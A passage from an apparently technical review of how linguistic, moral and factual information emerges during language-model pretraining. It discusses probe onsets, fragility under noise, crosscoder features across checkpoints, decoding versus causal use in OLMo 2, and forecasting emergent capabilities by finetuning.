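The probes had to distinguish between paired sentences that differ in one property. The moral-words pairs differ in one verb ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"), and the sentiment pairs differ in one adjective. In the syntax pairs, one sentence contains an error such as swapped words. In the moral-context pairs, the action stays the same, and whether it is wrong depends on a mild word. For example, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

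Onset is the first checkpoint at which average accuracy across all 16 layers reaches 0.70. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses no language model and whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

| Property | Words-only accuracy | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | Step 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | Step 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
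| Moral context | 0.63 | Step 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | Step 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The order of onsets exactly matches the order of words-only accuracy. Properties that are easier to predict from single words have earlier onsets, so the order may reflect the datasets more than the model. For moral words (onset at step 1,000) and sentiment, the average probe at onset was less accurate than the words-only classifier, which does not use the model.

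Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the order of onsets can't separate understanding of context from ease of reading, and uses a transfer test instead. The moral-context pairs come in four types, in which the moral judgment depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or a person's role. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth can't rely on a list of words, because the types share almost none of the words that determine the judgment. In the finished model, the probe scored 0.85, against 0.60 for the words-only classifier. Transfer accuracy was 0.55 at initialization, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and levelled off near 0.82 by about step 9,000. These results are good evidence that the hidden states combine information from several words.

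The exact onset for moral context is much less certain. Four different splits of the pairs into training and test sets gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, so it could come before or after the onset for syntax. Each test set has only 80 sentences, so an accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about five percentage points. Averaging over layers does little to reduce this error, because every layer processes the same sentences. The other three onsets come from a single split. All the splits use the same training run, so they don't show how much the onsets would vary between models trained with different seeds.

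### How a fixed threshold shapes the order

A threshold of 0.70 is easier to reach for a property whose accuracy will eventually be 0.96 than for one that levels off at 0.77. Starting from 0.50, it lies 43% of the way to the final value for moral words, but 74% of the way for moral context. To see the effect, suppose that two accuracies rise at the same relative speed towards different plateaus P:

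$$a(t) = 0.5 + (P - 0.5)\left(1 - e^{-t/3000}\right)$$

The curve crosses 0.70 at step 1,712 when P = 0.96 and at step 4,050 when P = 0.77. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the measured onsets are steps 2,000 and 5,000. These match the onsets reported for sentiment and moral context, even though the two properties in the example develop at the same rate.

The real curves seem to differ in shape too, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Reblitz-Richardson describes the single-word properties as appearing in a sharp step and the others as rising gradually. Even the sharp rise took more than one interval, with accuracy on moral words rising from about 0.75 at step 1,000 to 0.94 at step 4,000. With a threshold of 0.80, moral context and syntax would have no onset. A threshold halfway up each curve would be fairer, but researchers can set it only after seeing the plateau.

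The plateau at 0.77 could be a limit of the model or of the probe. Averaging over tokens discards word order, which matters for both properties that stopped there. Behavioural evidence suggests that the probe is at least partly responsible. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports that Pythia 1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement, tested with sentence pairs from BLiMP, rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The syntax probe on OLMo 2 1B reached 0.70 only at 12.6 billion tokens.

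These are different models and the syntax pairs cover more than agreement, so we can't calculate a lag from the numbers. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since the agreement test compares two completions while the probe classifies each sentence by itself. But the comparison shows that a late probe onset is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The study didn't test whether OLMo 2, when prompted, could make the same judgements as any of the four probes, so it can't show how much earlier, if at all, the probes succeeded. In an exploratory analysis of Olmo 3 7B, the layers where moral information was easiest to decode differed from those where interventions most affected the output. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat this difference as a result, because the best layer for decoding changed with the probe's random seed.

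### Adding noise to a saturated probe

Once a probe scores 0.95, its accuracy has little room to change. Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposes a measure called fragility. It adds random noise to the hidden states and finds the smallest amount that makes the trained probe fail:

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

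A low σ* means that the information is fragile. For moral words, σ* averaged over the layers fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, so the information seemed to become more fragile even though accuracy stayed near 0.95.

But σ* also depends on the size of the hidden states. If a sentence lies at distance m from the probe's decision boundary, noise pushes it across with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every sentence is on the correct side at distance m, accuracy drops to 0.6 when σ is about 3.9m. Doubling all the hidden states therefore doubles both m and σ*, without making the two groups of sentences any easier to separate.

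Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling the hidden states at each layer and checkpoint to a standard size. The decline then disappeared, and σ* rose slightly from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. A large difference between layers also mostly disappeared, because hidden states in late layers are about eight times as large as those in early layers. For moral words, corrected fragility is almost as flat as accuracy and shows no development after step 4,000 that accuracy missed.

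Fragility may be more useful for comparing models at the same layer. The study fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 model, one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. The probes' best accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 for each copy. After correction for scale, σ* was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the fables and repeated-statements copies, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero, and the study fine-tuned only one model per text.

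### Features shared between checkpoints

With a linear probe, researchers can find only properties they thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from the hidden states, each active on a small share of tokens, and researchers then name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Training a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint would produce sets of features that don't line up. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once:

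$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta$$

Here a^θ(x) is the hidden state of checkpoint θ on token x, f(x) is the list of feature activations, and σ is a function that keeps most of them at zero. Every checkpoint has its own decoder, W_dec, which turns the shared features back into that checkpoint's hidden state. Training penalises active features in proportion to the length of their decoder vectors. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint's hidden state, its decoder vector for that checkpoint shrinks towards zero, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

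In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Some features existed at initialization and faded later. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000, and feature directions before that point were nearly perpendicular to those after it. The checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the turning point is uncertain by at least a billion tokens.

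Most of these later features persisted in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is a high share, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 66% of the 32.

More complex features, as rated by another language model, tended to peak later, but the correlation across 100 features was only 0.31. In Pythia 6.9B, features for the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads formed much earlier in Olsson and colleagues' models, within the first 5 billion tokens, or about 2,400 Pythia steps. The onset of induction therefore depends heavily on whether researchers measure heads or features. The features may represent more specialised versions of the behaviour, or they may be slow to settle in the one layer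 that Ge and colleagues examined.

A model may contain a feature without using it. Ge and colleagues estimate use by multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient of a task score with respect to that activation. They report that these estimates connect feature development to task performance, but the method assumes that the score changes linearly as the feature is removed.

Bayazit and colleagues define the effect of a feature by what happens when one sets it to zero. Their measure of error on agreement is

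$$m = \ln p(\text{wrong word}) - \ln p(\text{right word})$$

and the indirect effect (IE) is m after the removal minus m before. If removing a feature lowers the right word's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises the wrong word's from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.81. They then compare checkpoints with a score called RelIE:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

A feature with scores of 0, 0.18 and 0.82 at three checkpoints has most of its effect at the last one. Since the score uses absolute values, a feature that harms agreement at an early checkpoint and helps it by the same amount at a later one would score the same as a feature that has the same effect at both.

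In Pythia 1B, the important features at 1 billion tokens included detectors for word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, the model had features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Agreement accuracy then stayed level until 286 billion tokens, but important features kept appearing, including one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, the languages shared more of their agreement features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar.

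Much of the change that Bayazit and colleagues describe therefore came after the capability. Their method could not have given a precise lead time, because they chose a few checkpoints by looking for changes in accuracy and hidden states, then trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. Their evidence that the model uses the features is also indirect. They used gradients to approximate the effect of removing features. These approximations usually agree well with real removals but, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, do not guarantee a causal effect.

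### Order of mention in OLMo 2

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) measured decoding, use and behaviour on the same task. Each prompt lists four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and then asks what one of the people eats. Fully trained models represent the question by the position of the relevant fact in the list, regardless of the person's name.

To decode the position, Zhou averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over many lists, separately for questions about the first, second, third and fourth fact. R² is the share of the variation in hidden states on new lists that these four averages explain. Because the method only takes averages, it is much less able than a trained classifier to learn the task itself. To test whether the model uses the position, Zhou added the average difference between two positions to the hidden state. If the question was about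 the first fact and the edit changed the encoded position to the second, a model that uses the position should answer with the second person's food.

| Training tokens of OLMo 2 7B | R² for position | Correct answers | Edit has the intended effect | Random edit has that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.00 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 0.29 | 24.9% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| 42 billion | 0.52 | 50.0% | 25.1% | 14.6% |
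| 210 billion | 0.74 | 67.4% | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| 3.9 trillion | 0.66 | 89.2% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished model | 0.71 | 92.4% | 33.1% | 1.8% |

At 17 billion tokens, a probe could partly decode the position, but the model chose among the four foods no better than chance, and edits worked no better than random ones. By 42 billion tokens, edits had a specific effect and the model answered correctly half the time. The position was therefore decodable before the model used it or answered better than chance, and those two changes appeared at the same checkpoint.

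Position became decodable between 5 and 17 billion tokens, and accuracy rose above guessing between 17 and 42 billion, so the first change could have preceded the second by anywhere from almost zero to 37 billion tokens, or about 9,000 steps. Behaviour had also started to change by 17 billion tokens. The model had learned to name one of the listed foods, which it almost never did at 5 billion, but it could not yet choose the right one.

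In the table, the edit worked half the time at 210 billion tokens but only 15% of the time at 3.9 trillion, although the model answered far more questions correctly at the later checkpoint. The R² values are for the best layer at each checkpoint, but the edit results are for one fixed layer, and the layers where the edit worked changed over training. A researcher who tested edits only at that fixed layer could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the position.

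Internal measures can also appear to lag behind behaviour. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities Pythia gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The probability of correct forms started to rise by about 100 million training tokens, but the words' internal vectors began to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But a vector can rotate during training without losing information, so its distance from the final direction doesn't show when a word's meaning became decodable.

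### Facts and the format of the question

The point in training at which a behaviour appears also depends on how researchers test for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, including some from after pretraining. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. A fact counted as known in a format once the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten phrasings.

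They argue that if the model drew on one store of facts for every format, a fact known in one format should be available in any other format the model can handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact was not available by the expected checkpoint. The figure for the 32-billion-weight model was 50.3%.

These percentages overstate the case against a single store. Elhelo and colleagues considered a model able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right in that format. All formats might use the same store, with multiple choice requiring a stronger memory than sentence completion. In that case, when multiple choice first passed the 25% mark, up to three quarters of the facts would still be stored too weakly for it, and many of these would count as violations. They also ran a test that allows some facts and some formats to be harder than others. They still found that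 the difficulty of a fact depended on the format, and this dependence explained 23% of the variance in the final model.

They also intervened on finished models. In OLMo 2 7B, they searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on its target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. This suggests that the model uses separate components for the same fact in different formats, but it does not show when the separation arose.

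A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge at that checkpoint. If a probe decoded a fact before the model could answer a multiple-choice question about it, the model might already have been able to answer an open question. Facts learned in formats that require the model to produce the answer usually carried over to other formats, while facts learned in multiple choice often did not. Hakimi and colleagues found a similar gap within a single format, where OLMo often had the right person's name among its ten most probable answers before it ranked that name first.

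### Finetuning as a test of latent capability

Instead of decoding hidden states, researchers can train the whole checkpoint on examples of a task and see whether the capability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They plotted performance against pretraining loss and described it with a flat line that bends upwards at a loss of E:

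$$\text{performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L, 0) + B$$

On MMLU and GSM8K, finetuning made performance start to improve at a higher loss, so weaker checkpoints could do the tasks. This shift was the same for models of different sizes at equal loss, and it grew with the number of finetuning examples.

Like training a probe, finetuning might itself teach the task. The bend in the finetuned curve partly controls for this, because checkpoints before the bend received the same examples and stayed near chance. Pretraining must therefore have supplied something that the examples didn't. But the capability may still have been incomplete, since finetuning could have added the missing part. Finetuning also changes the model that researchers want to study, so it shows less than editing a hidden state does about what information the original model uses.

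Snell and colleagues use the effect of the examples to make a forecast. They fit

$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose that the bend is at a loss of 2.34 with 7,000 examples and 2.25 with 1,000. With α = 1, the formula puts it at about 2.0 for a prompt with five examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1, and is still at chance when prompted, could use this to estimate how much further the loss has to fall.

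The researchers tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, using only checkpoints from before the capability appeared. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four, and often much closer. The maximum range of the forecast varied by task, from 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in training compute. This tests forecasting directly, although the researchers already knew that larger models could do these tasks.

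An error of 0.1 in loss can be large compared with that range. Suppose a model's loss is 0.4 above the lowest it could reach, and this gap is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Reducing the loss by 0.1 then takes almost seven times as much compute. A forecast that is off by 0.1 could therefore miss the capability's appearance by more than the whole forecasting range, so it would need a smaller error to be useful to a developer.

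The method also needs a defined task with enough worked examples to finetune on. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured performance on a separate validation set. To forecast a capability that has no dataset, a developer would first have to write the examples.
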